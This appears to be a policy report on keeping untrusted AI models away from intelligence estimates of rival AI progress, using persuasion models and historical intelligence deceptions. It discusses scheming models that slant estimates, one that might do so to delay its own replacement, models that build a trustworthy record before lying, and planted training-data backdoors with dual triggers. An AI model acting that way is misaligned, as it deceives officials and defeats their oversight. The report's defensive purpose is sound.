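*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that this hope can fail. In its example, a buyer thinks a product has a 50 per cent chance of being good and will buy at 75 per cent. If the seller had to run one public test, its best choice would pass every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose instead that the seller tests in secret and reveals only one result. It can always run one test, and (to choose a number for the paper's formula) there is a 50 per cent chance each time that it can run another. The seller uses a stricter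 test that passes only a fifth of bad products, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the buyer a pass if it gets one. With the repeats, a third of bad products still end up with a pass.

A buyer who took the pass at face value would be 83 per cent sure that the product was good. A buyer who understands the game is only 75 per cent sure, but that is enough to buy, so secrecy leaves the seller no worse off. The result holds only if the seller can run at least one test and the buyer has a response that the seller likes no better than the intended outcomes. The second condition is always met if the seller wants a sale whatever the quality.

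*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives more reason to think that a reader's suspicion helps. In its model, the adviser runs one public test and may then run more in secret. The adviser can't achieve its full influence if the reader is unsure enough about how many more tests it could run, and if it would be tempted to add a favourable result after its best public test. The reader then suspects that an adviser who reports nothing more is hiding bad results. But this protection seems to require at least three possible decisions, such as keeping the rules, loosening them a little or abolishing them. When there are only two, the adviser's best public test either gets it the decision it wants or proves that the other decision is right, so it has nothing to gain from another test.

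The two papers also define equilibrium differently, and Dai and colleagues' definition is stricter about what readers may believe after an unexpected disclosure. An agency would be unwise to rely on readers' suspicion when the decision is a simple yes or no.

An adviser might also be able to alter a result after seeing it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) finds that raising the chance of this can help the reader and can abruptly reduce the adviser's gain. Presumably a reader who trusts the report less stops acting on weak evidence. An agency that labels an estimate as partly the work of an untrusted model might get some of that benefit.

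### When nobody knows the bias

The most serious problem with applying these models is that they assume the reader knows what the adviser wants. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the reader knows the direction and size of the bias. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction. Officials don't know what aims a misaligned AI has, or whether the AI they are using is misaligned at all.

Suppose an official reads that the lead is five months and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has subtracted two months from the estimate. If the figure gives no clue either way, the best correction is to add 0.2 months. If the model did subtract two months, 1.8 months of the slant remain. If the official thinks the model was equally likely to have added two months, the best correction is zero and the whole slant remains. The official can widen the range of uncertainty but can't move its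 midpoint, so it is reasonable for the leverage scores to count a slant in full.

People who doubt an adviser often give more weight to statements that seem to go against the adviser's interests. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied analysts who might have a reason to praise a company's shares. They found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives prevents even an honest analyst from conveying everything they know. Under some conditions honest analysts could credibly deliver bad news, but never good news.

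If officials feared only that a model would exaggerate China's progress, they could similarly put more trust in a report that China was behind. But a model that wanted to delay its own replacement might have a reason to write that report. Unless officials know which way a model is biased, they can't tell which findings go against its interests.

Doubt about an expert's motives can distort honest advice too. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* reports an experiment in which people playing experts recommended one of two actions to decision makers, who could also reject both. When the decision makers weren't sure whether the expert earned more from one of the actions, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts tended to recommend the action a biased expert would not favor, even when it was worse, because that advice looked less suspicious. The decision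 makers didn't seem to discount the advice enough for either effect, although they discounted slightly too much when they knew about a bias.

The participants were people playing for money in a laboratory, so the effect sizes may not apply to AI. The mechanism plausibly could carry over, because a reward-seeking model would also have reason to avoid conclusions that its reviewers distrusted.

Communication can be better when an adviser's bias is unknown. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many cases in which both sides do better if the adviser doesn't have to disclose its bias, and hiding it lets the more biased kind of adviser communicate more precisely. An agency that managed to learn a model's aims might therefore get vaguer advice from it. On a protected topic, learning those aims would still be worthwhile, because the agency could stop using the model.

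A long record of accurate work on routine topics is weak evidence that a model with unknown aims is safe to use on a protected estimate. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses an adviser of uncertain motives who becomes credible by being reliable, and describes situations in which the adviser gains by exploiting that reputation. A patient schemer would count a rival's chips accurately for years, then slant an estimate that has a large effect on decisions. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest model's.

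## How false estimates of rival weapons survived review

Foreign spies, anxious analysts and officials with budgets to defend have all misled governments about rival weapons, and the false estimates often passed every check the agencies had. In the four cases below, the errors lasted from about two years to more than thirty. Deliberate deception caused only two of them. The other two, over the missile gap and Iraq's aluminium tubes, were mostly honest mistakes, but a review that misses an honest mistake would probably also miss a deliberate slant of the same size.

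| Case | False belief | Who slanted or erred | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles | American agencies, with the Air Force usually highest | Satellite photographs and other new intelligence | Almost 4 years |
| Ames reports | Soviet and Russian weapons research was stronger than it was | Soviet intelligence, and CIA officers who left out warnings | The arrest of Aldrich Ames and a damage assessment | About 9 years |
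| Operation SHOCKER | America had succeeded with a new nerve agent | The FBI and the American armed forces | A book published in 2000 | More than 30 years, at least in public |
| Aluminium tubes | Iraq was buying parts for uranium centrifuges | The CIA, over objections from two departments | International inspectors, then American inquiries | About 2 years |

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach America from Soviet territory. Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. That December, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review drafted in 1968, calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. By August 1958 the agencies expected 100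 Soviet missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

A year later the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reconvened a panel of missile experts from industry and the armed forces. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but the Soviet Union had made only 15, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history. The experts decided that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. Although the evidence had weakened a good deal, they changed little except the date. According to the CIA's review, the estimators meant to adjust their figures gradually.

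In February 1960 the agencies switched from counting missiles to counting launchers, which limit how many missiles a country can fire at once. They assumed that one factory was producing ICBMs for the low end of their range, and two for the high end. The table compares those figures with the revised estimates of September 1961, from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and with the numbers analysts later established.

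| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agreed estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Agreed estimate, Sept 1961 | Air Force, Sept 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | About 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | About 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

The agreed range for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the true number. The Army and Navy favoured the low end and the Air Force the high end, so a reader could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the truth lay between them.

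Many people reviewed the estimate, but they all relied on the same thin evidence. The agencies shared everything they had and invited dissent, and the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. Tests showed that the missile worked, but the agencies had almost no evidence of how many the Soviet Union was building or where it was putting them. In February 1960 they had not identified a single launch site. The estimators reasoned that the Soviet Union could have deployed missiles without their finding any evidence of it. That was sensible for a huge and secretive country, but it meant that failing to find launch sites did little to lower the estimate.

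Soviet boasts filled some of the gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted as fact that production had begun.

Some time in 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome for wide use, and to wait for a better model. The agencies missed this decision. The strongest evidence available was the continued testing, which wrongly suggested a wider deployment.

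Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in an unpublished note of February 1961. He wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no figures. They gave them because the threat was too important to leave out. A reader who saw only the range "140–200" would not have known how weak the evidence was.

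The agencies were also under pressure from the Air Force and the Senate. The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, and so would want more missiles than it needed for deterrence. The Air Force also stood to gain from a larger American missile programme, though that doesn't prove that it inflated its figures. In January 1960 senators questioned Dulles for hours about why the estimate had fallen. A week earlier the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had told a House committee that analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do, and some senators suspected a convenient change of method. The new method was better, but the estimate was still far too high.

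That April, a group of military and intelligence specialists reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The next full estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, opens by describing an extensive re-examination of all the evidence. Yet when Americans elected a president that November, the projection for mid-1961 was still largely the same.

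New intelligence resolved most of the dispute in 1961. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, personally examined satellite photographs in January and found no launchers, although launchers were large enough to spot easily. The agencies did not revise the formal estimate until September, by which time they also had better information from secret sources and intercepted signals. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new projection for mid-1963 proved correct, while the Air Force's was still nearly three times too high.

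Satellites were so useful here because launchers, like data centres but unlike algorithms, are big and stay in one place. The correction was less exact than people remember. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the September 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. That estimate gave 10 to 25, and analysts settled on four only later.

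By then, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the belief had influenced the very close election of 1960 and set patterns in the arms race that lasted through the cold war. The Bulletin argues that America's rush to build ICBMs hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The CIA's review accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The CIA has an interest in denying this, but the claim is plausible because the estimates were secret and Sputnik had alarmed the public before the first of the worst estimates appeared.

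### The reports that reached presidents after Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. He betrayed ten American agents that year, and at least nine of them died. He also revealed how the CIA ran its agents and checked that they were genuine, so the KGB could then offer the CIA convincing sources who were under KGB control. Russia's new intelligence service continued the practice after the Soviet Union collapsed.

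CIA director John Deutch gave the main figures in December 1995, after a damage assessment of some 900 reports. The CIA had sent out 35 reports from double agents without properly disclosing where they came from, and another 60 from agents it had doubts about, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995). Three of the 95 went to a president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, chair of the Senate intelligence committee, had put that number at 11, including at least one report for Bill Clinton shortly before he took office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995).

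The reports falsely described the Soviet Union, and later Russia, as still a superpower with strong military research. They may have exaggerated work on fighter aircraft and cruise missiles in particular. Deutch thought Moscow probably wanted to influence which weapons the Pentagon developed and bought. Ames's betrayal also removed the agents who could have corrected these claims, so the CIA had trouble seeing how far Russian military technology had declined.

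The CIA already required officers who passed on material from a double agent to tell readers so in the report. In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that officers had not done this, despite suspicions dating from 1986, when the Soviet Union was arresting and executing the agents Ames had named.

The weak point was a small group of reports officers in the CIA's Soviet division. They wrote the source description at the top of each report, and the agency's analysts had to rely on it. By Specter's count, one senior reports officer sent out double agents' information without a warning 27 times. He and his colleagues reportedly believed that the intelligence was good and that a warning would distract readers from it. The Pentagon was also pressing for raw Soviet military intelligence as fast as possible. The officer's successors also omitted the warnings, which suggests that his judgement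 was not the only problem.

Three former CIA directors insisted that they couldn't have known the agents were under Soviet control until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) called the failure to tell readers about these sources the most troubling finding. The CIA's inspector general had held 12 officers responsible, but 11 had already retired. Deutch said he would have dismissed two of the 12, and he set up an independent review of sensitive reports from human sources.

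Officials and lawmakers agreed much less about the harm. Specter first claimed that the reports had led America to waste billions of dollars on weapons. His counterpart in the House, Larry Combest, replied that the information was genuine, and that the KGB had handed it over to make its agents credible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* noted that the F-22 fighter, which some critics linked to the reports, dated from before Ames began spying. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that the reports had not significantly influenced any decision on policy, military doctrine or budgets. Deutch put the effect on weapons programmes between negligible and marginal. But he had also told Congress that tainted reports "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996).

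These findings are compatible if the reports biased the general picture without deciding any single purchase. An inquiry would find that kind of effect hardest to measure. A CIA memorandum shows that the damage assessment team planned to work out the impact with the people who had read the reports, but few readers can reconstruct what they would have believed without a particular report. Combest's point is also less reassuring than he intended, because a controlled source that supplies true information for years is building the trust it needs for a lie, as in Sobel's model of credibility.

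### Operation SHOCKER

America ran the same kind of deception against Moscow. From 1959 the FBI used an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent in Operation SHOCKER, which lasted more than 20 years. In the 1960s Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal, the army's centre for chemical weapons, and gave Soviet military intelligence thousands of pages of documents. Most were genuine, but some falsely described success with a nerve agent that American chemists had failed to make stable enough to use. The plan was to get Soviet laboratories to waste money trying to develop it.

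Reviewers in Moscow must have found the case difficult to judge. Cassidy was a real sergeant with real access, and most of what he supplied would have proved accurate when checked. The surest way to test the false part was to try the chemistry, which was what the Americans wanted. Soviet intelligence may have guessed the truth before the journalist David Wise told the story in his 2000 book *Cassidy's Run*.

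Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued the same year that deception of this kind may have spurred the Soviet programmes it was meant to mislead. He was mainly concerned with a related effort to persuade Moscow that America was still secretly developing biological weapons after President Nixon renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then greatly expanded its own secret programme. Wise suspected that deception had a similar effect on chemical weapons, because Soviet chemists began work on the Novichok nerve agents in the early 1970s.

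The timing fits, but it is most of the evidence. The Soviet Union had both kinds of programme before the deceptions began, and its weapons scientists had their own reasons to ask for more money. Soviet leaders, who were themselves cheating, might have assumed that America was cheating too even without the FBI's deceptions. The argument remains a plausible hypothesis unless Soviet records show that the false reports reached the decision-makers and changed their minds.

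It is still a useful warning for anyone who makes up a weapon for a rival to copy, because the rival might succeed in building it. AI seems well suited to this kind of deception. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

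In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. One of its analysts concluded that they were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed America's leading centrifuge experts, objected almost at once. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge, and they closely matched the ones Iraq already used in 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

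The right answer was therefore available inside the American government well over a year before the agencies finished the main estimate in October 2002.

| Occasion | What the audience learned about the dispute |
|---|---|
| Television interview, September 2002 | Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes |
| Secret estimate, October 2002 | Most agencies saw the tubes as compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. A parenthesis gave Energy's view that they probably were not part of one, and an annex set out the State Department's objections |
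| Public version, October 2002 | Most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and some thought they were for conventional weapons. It didn't say who |
| Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, February 2003 | Powell, the secretary of state, acknowledged that some experts disagreed, and mentioned that Iraq did too |

The secret estimate included the dissent, and an attentive reader could find it. But "most agencies" was a count of votes, which gave an agency with no centrifuge engineers the same weight as one with dozens. The public version reduced the Departments of Energy and State to "some", so its readers could not tell that the minority included the people who knew most about the subject.

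The dissenters also disagreed with each other. Energy agreed with the majority, based on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, so a reader who cared only about that conclusion could skip the argument over the tubes. State's intelligence bureau rejected both that conclusion and the majority's view of the tubes. The Army's specialists in ground weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets, which let the CIA cite experts who supported its view.

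Congress authorised the use of force within two weeks of receiving the estimate, and reportedly no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. The tubes were one of several arguments for the war, which might well have happened without them. In March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, international inspectors reported that they found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. American inquiries reached much the same conclusion in 2004.

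### How an AI analyst would differ

These cases are better evidence about reviewers than about AI. Reviewers would face many of the same problems whether a false claim came from a spy, an honest analyst or a model. But none of the cases involved AI, so they can't show whether a model would slant an estimate, how often it would do so, or how well it would lie. They are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody eventually exposed.

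A scheming model would not leave the kind of evidence a spy does, because it needs no payments or meetings. Investigators eventually matched Ames's bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet contact. A controlled source also has a handler, who might defect or talk.

On the other hand, an agency can test a model in ways it could never test a spy. It can keep an exact copy, give it the same documents with one fact changed, and repeat the question a thousand times. The CIA couldn't rerun its Moscow sources to see whether they would tell someone else a different story. This is a large advantage, but only if the agency keeps records and acts on what it finds. The arrests of 1985 and 1986 were strong evidence that something was wrong, but the CIA kept distributing unlabelled reports for years.

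The reports officers are probably the closest human parallel to a language model in an agency. They passed raw material to analysts and described sources that the analysts could not examine. A model that condenses hundreds of reports into a page does the same job. It might drop a warning about a source to mislead the analyst or because it was told to be brief, and the analyst would see the same page either way. An honest model that dropped such a warning could therefore pass on a foreign service's slant as easily as those officers did.

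Using one model on many desks would also make things worse by reducing disagreement, which did some good in these cases even when it came too late. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence on Soviet missiles as the Americans but started from different assumptions. They made better estimates of ICBMs, although they did poorly on medium-range missiles. Engineers at the Energy Department got the tubes right because they had their own knowledge of centrifuges.

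Suppose six agencies review an estimate and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a slant. If their chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. If all six rely on the same model to choose and summarise the evidence, that chance could fall to nearly 30 per cent. Even without a shared model, agencies are not fully independent, as the missile gap showed, but sharing one would make them less so. A rival team can also introduce new errors, as many historians think the outside critics in the 1976 Team B exercise did.

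A model may also be better than any of these people at explaining itself. The CIA's case on the tubes satisfied many readers with technical detail that few of them could check. A language model can produce such detail on any subject and answer each objection. Kent was at least willing to write down that his numbers rested on very little. A fluent explanation is useful when it leads to something a reader can verify, such as the thickness of a tube's wall, but otherwise it should not count for much. Even a senator who knew no engineering could have asked which agencies employed people who had built a centrifuge.

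## Keeping untrusted models away from the protected topics

Reviewers took years to catch the false estimates of rival weapons, so an agency shouldn't count on review alone for its protected topics. It can also keep untrusted models from shaping estimates on those topics.

Testing models is worthwhile, but a model that passes is still untrusted and still needs to be kept away from the protected topics. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, compare such testing to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but can't prove that someone is trustworthy. They want agencies to look for eight kinds of behaviour, including lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, first in controlled tests and then in real, low-stakes work with unclassified material.

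Someone may also plant a hidden aim deliberately. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) warns that a foreign government or an insider could tamper with a model's training so that it secretly serves them. Analysts might then rely on a system that consistently underrates an adversary. In research it cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models whose sizes differed more than twentyfold, though all were much smaller than today's leading models. An attacker could also make the behaviour depend on two triggers appearing together, so that it stayed dormant in the developer's tests. Restricting where analysts use a model protects an estimate whether the hidden aim arose by accident or was planted.

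### The procedure

The agency starts by writing down its protected topics as precise questions, along with the decisions that depend on them. It draws candidates from the ranking by leverage. "How many months do China's best unreleased models trail America's?" is narrow enough for an analyst to know whether a task falls under it, whereas "Chinese AI" is too broad to enforce because it covers thousands of routine reports. The list should also include any input that could push one of these estimates across a threshold by itself, such as the share of China's chips in use, but not everything the estimates cite, because that would soon restrict almost all of the agency's work.

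The list of protected topics should stay secret, because a foreign service could use it to find the estimates most worth corrupting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the New York Times reported in December 2026 that hackers with suspected ties to China had breached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, though Reuters could not confirm the report. Untrusted models shouldn't see the list either, since a scheming one could instead slant its answers on a related question that nobody was watching.

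Next, the agency maps every point where a model is involved in work on each question. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer* divides government staff work into five stages: requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and follow-through. A model can affect an estimate even before the analysis stage, by helping to word the question. The most reliable way to find these points is probably to trace each key judgement in one finished estimate back to the original documents, checking at every handover which software selected, translated, shortened or reworded the material. Besides chatbots, the analysts may find a model behind the office search box, the automatic meeting notes, or the word processor's button for improving a sentence.

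Officials then choose a level of restriction for each point and name one person who answers for it. This is how the result might look for an estimate of America's lead:

| Where a model could enter | Restriction | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the question | No model | Senior analyst |
| Deciding what to collect | No model | Collection manager |
| Searching Chinese publications | Narrow tool | Head of the open-source team |
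| Translating | Narrow tool | An analyst who reads Chinese |
| Working through long technical papers | General model, with the work redone | Technical analyst |
| Choosing tests and calculating the lag | No model | Technical analyst |
| Describing how reliable each source is | No model | Senior analyst |
| Drafting the key judgements | No model | Senior analyst |
| Shortening the report for a briefing | No model | Briefer |

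For most of the points, the senior analyst is a better owner than the agency's chief AI officer, because the analyst has to defend the estimate. The owner shouldn't be someone whose job is to spread AI through the agency. Directive 505 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires every American intelligence agency to appoint a chief AI officer. That officer oversees the agency's models and can say which ones are running where, but the directive also makes faster adoption a goal. Responsibility for AI-assisted work was already a concern in 2024, when a report from Harvard's Belfer Center called for new wording in the American analytic standards to make clear who owns the analysis.

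People will sometimes need to break the rules, for example when the only analyst who reads Chinese is ill, so the last step is to record exceptions. Before the work starts, the owner should write down which model the analyst will use, for what, why, and when the permission ends. The waiver rules in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) are a good starting point. They allowed a chief AI officer to waive a safeguard for up to a year, but the officer could not delegate that power and had to inform the department's head and the president's national security adviser within three days. A year is too long for a protected question, so an exception should probably lapse when the analysts finish the estimate.

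The record should also include what the model produced. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), Suitor recommends recording what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells AI to intelligence agencies, but the advice is sound because a reviewer who sees only a summary does not know what went into it, even if the analyst who asked for it does.

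Agencies should also count the exceptions, because exceptions can become routine. At the CIA, officers kept leaving out warnings about double agents even after the colleagues who began the practice had left. If half of the estimates on a protected question relied on exceptions, the restriction would offer little protection.

### Three levels of restriction

Under the strictest rule, analysts use no language models and rely on keyword search, spreadsheets, dictionaries and human translators. A less strict rule allows narrow tools whose output a person can verify, such as a search tool that ranks documents or translation software that shows the original alongside. The loosest rule allows a general model to do the work, but people then redo any part that the key judgements depend on.

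In the CIA journal's article on delegation, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, separates sensing (collecting information) from sense-making (interpreting it). A translation tool takes over a little of the sensing, while a general model can also take over sense-making. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) lists forming hypotheses, settling competing interpretations and assessing confidence as parts of sense-making. If a model did this work, a president who thought he was relying on an analyst would be relying on the model without having chosen to.

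There seem to be no published measurements of how much analyst time each level takes, so the hours here come from an invented example. A team has to estimate the lead from 3,000 Chinese documents, of which about 60 matter.

- With no model, analysts skim all 3,000 at four minutes each (200 hours), study the 60 for an hour each, and spend 100 hours on analysis and drafting.
- With narrow tools, they skim the 300 documents that the search tool ranks highest and a random 200 of the rest (33 hours). They study the 60 with a translation alongside (45 hours) and spend the same 100 hours on analysis and drafting.
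- With a general model, they spend 20 hours running it and reading its work. They skim a random 200 of the documents it rejected (13 hours), study the 60 (45 hours), and redo the most important analysis and drafting (70 hours).

| Level | Hours | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 360 | Slants from the models on analysts' own desks | Slants already in the material, people's own biases, and documents nobody has time to read |
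| Narrow tools | 178 | Invented facts, and mistranslations in passages that somebody checks | Important documents that the tool ranks too low |
| General model, work redone | 148 | Errors in whatever people redo | A misleading framing of the question, and anything people don't redo |

Narrow tools provide most of the saving in this example. Allowing a general model saves only another 30 hours, because redoing the work properly takes so long. A team that skipped the redoing would need about 20 hours instead of 148. It would be strongly tempted to do so when a deadline was close, which makes this level the hardest to enforce. With 300 documents instead of 3,000, a team without any model would need only 180 hours, so a complete ban adds little work when there isn't much to read.

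The random sample is meant to catch a search tool that buries important documents. If 20 of the 2,700 low-ranked documents are important, a sample of 200 has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only three are important, the chance is 21 per cent. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a tool that hides many important documents, but poorly against one that hides only a few decisive reports. Analysts can also run a plain keyword search for the names of laboratories and engineers, which returns every document containing those names, and then check which of them the tool ranked low.

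A tool is narrow only if it can do little beyond its assigned task. A general model asked to translate a document might recognise that it bears on a pending decision and choose its words accordingly. A small program that only translates is much less likely to be able to do that. Showing the original alongside the translation helps only if someone who reads Chinese compares the two, at least for disputed phrases such as *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI).

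People who redo a general model's work should finish their own version before reading the model's. Otherwise they will tend to ask whether the model's argument is reasonable, and a slanted argument can still be reasonable.

### Indirect routes

An analyst who never opens a chatbot can still pick up a model's slant from the material they read. An office working on a protected question may read the model-written summaries on the CIA's OSIRIS platform without thinking of them as AI output. Analysts can use a summary to find documents, but they should base the estimate on the originals. Because the model chose which documents to summarise, someone should also search the collection without it. Reports from other offices and allied services raise the same problem, and their authors may not have noted where a model was involved.

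Journalists, think tanks and companies also use models to write. If ten articles put China five months behind, all ten writers might have asked the same model, even though the articles look like independent opinions. Analysts usually can't tell from a text whether a person wrote it, but they can count the original sources behind the articles and give more weight to evidence that doesn't begin as text, such as a satellite photograph or a downloaded model that they can test.

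Public writing can also influence models. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 and gave users a way past the model's safeguards. A government could try something similar with articles about its own AI programme, hoping that a rival's analysts would later consult a model trained on those articles.

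AI companies supply some of the best evidence on rival models, because they have the chips and staff to test them. They also have commercial reasons to make a rival look strong or weak, and they may use their own models to run and grade the tests. If an agency bans a company's model from work on an estimate, the model's judgements could still reach the estimate through the company's report. ExecutiveBiz reported that the CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as the single point of contact for industry. That office should ask every company which models helped to choose, run, grade or describe the tests, and whether the agency can have the raw answers. CAISI or another government tester could then rerun the tests that mattered most. A company's claims about the safety of its own models would be harder to check this way, since outsiders may not have the access they need.

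Models that help decide what to collect are the hardest to guard against. Suppose a model keeps recommending that the agency watch large data centres and never suggests checking warehouses full of chips. The agency will gather a lot of evidence about data centres and none about warehouses, so a reviewer will have no original documents about the warehouses to consult. The gap can also grow by itself, because a model that looks for patterns in past reports will find most of them where the agency has already looked.

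People should therefore set the collection priorities for protected questions. If there are too many choices for people to make them all, the agency could reserve part of its effort, perhaps a fifth, for targets that people pick before they see the model's suggestions. Comparing the findings from the two groups of targets would give some evidence of whether the model's suggestions are slanted.

### What the existing rules cover

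No published American rule restricts the use of AI on particular intelligence questions or explicitly addresses models with hidden aims, but several existing rules would help. Under Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should consider possible deception, motivation and bias when they describe a source, and explain any change from earlier judgements. The directive does not mention AI, but an agency could ask for the same when a model contributes to an estimate.

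Directive 505, on AI, doesn't fill the gap. It requires agencies to reduce "unintended bias" in their systems but refers them to Directive 203 for bias in analysis. A lawyer could stretch the term "unintended bias" to cover a scheming model's slant, since the agency didn't intend it. But ODNI mostly discusses such bias alongside discrimination, privacy and civil liberties, so a slanted estimate of Chinese AI could easily be covered by neither directive.

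The sourcing rules are more useful. Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source with the relevant information, which discourages them from relying on summaries. If they substantially change the description of a secret source, they must note the change and explain it. A model that dropped a warning about a source would break that rule, and a reviewer who compared the two descriptions would notice. But the directive covers the sources analysts used. It bars them from adding citations solely to show how widely they searched, so a reader can't see what a model left out.

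In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information that includes instructions for generative AI, Federal News Network reported. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. The detail is needed because the same model can give different results with a different version, prompt or setting. When a commercial provider repackages someone else's data, the citation should show who created the data and what the provider changed. That helps with the indirect routes, but the standard only requires analysts to disclose a model's role and doesn't limit that role.

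The 2024 framework came closest to a limit. It prohibited agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. It also treated AI as the sole producer of finished intelligence as a "high-impact" use, which required a risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, an independent evaluation. The word "solely" left a large gap, because an agency could argue that an AI-written report was no longer covered once an analyst had rewritten a paragraph. The framework appears to have been in force when the CIA produced its first AI-generated report, but Semafor's brief account doesn't mention whether the report carried a warning.

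The framework has probably lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". This guidance presumably includes the framework, which the administration published as the memorandum's companion. The 2025 text of Directive 505 requires agencies to adopt the framework's restrictions as a minimum, so part of the directive depends on rules that no longer seem to apply.

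Directive 505 also requires agencies to register their models, audit them, and tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may skip the notice for operational or security reasons, which could well apply to the most sensitive estimates. Most of the directive doesn't cover free public chatbots that officers use on the same terms as everyone else, so an agency that mapped only its registered models would miss those.

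Trump's memorandum ordered new rules to replace the old ones. Officials had until 3 September to issue a policy and a classified annex on AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing. An agency should check those documents before it writes its own restrictions, as they may already include some. The memorandum itself requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modifications would protect against later tampering, but not against an aim the model already had when it arrived.

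Contracts may be the quickest way to add more rules. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. An agency could also require companies to disclose which models helped produce their evaluations. A lasting rule could go in the intelligence standard on AI assurance that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for, which Pistillo and Stix hoped would cover scheming.

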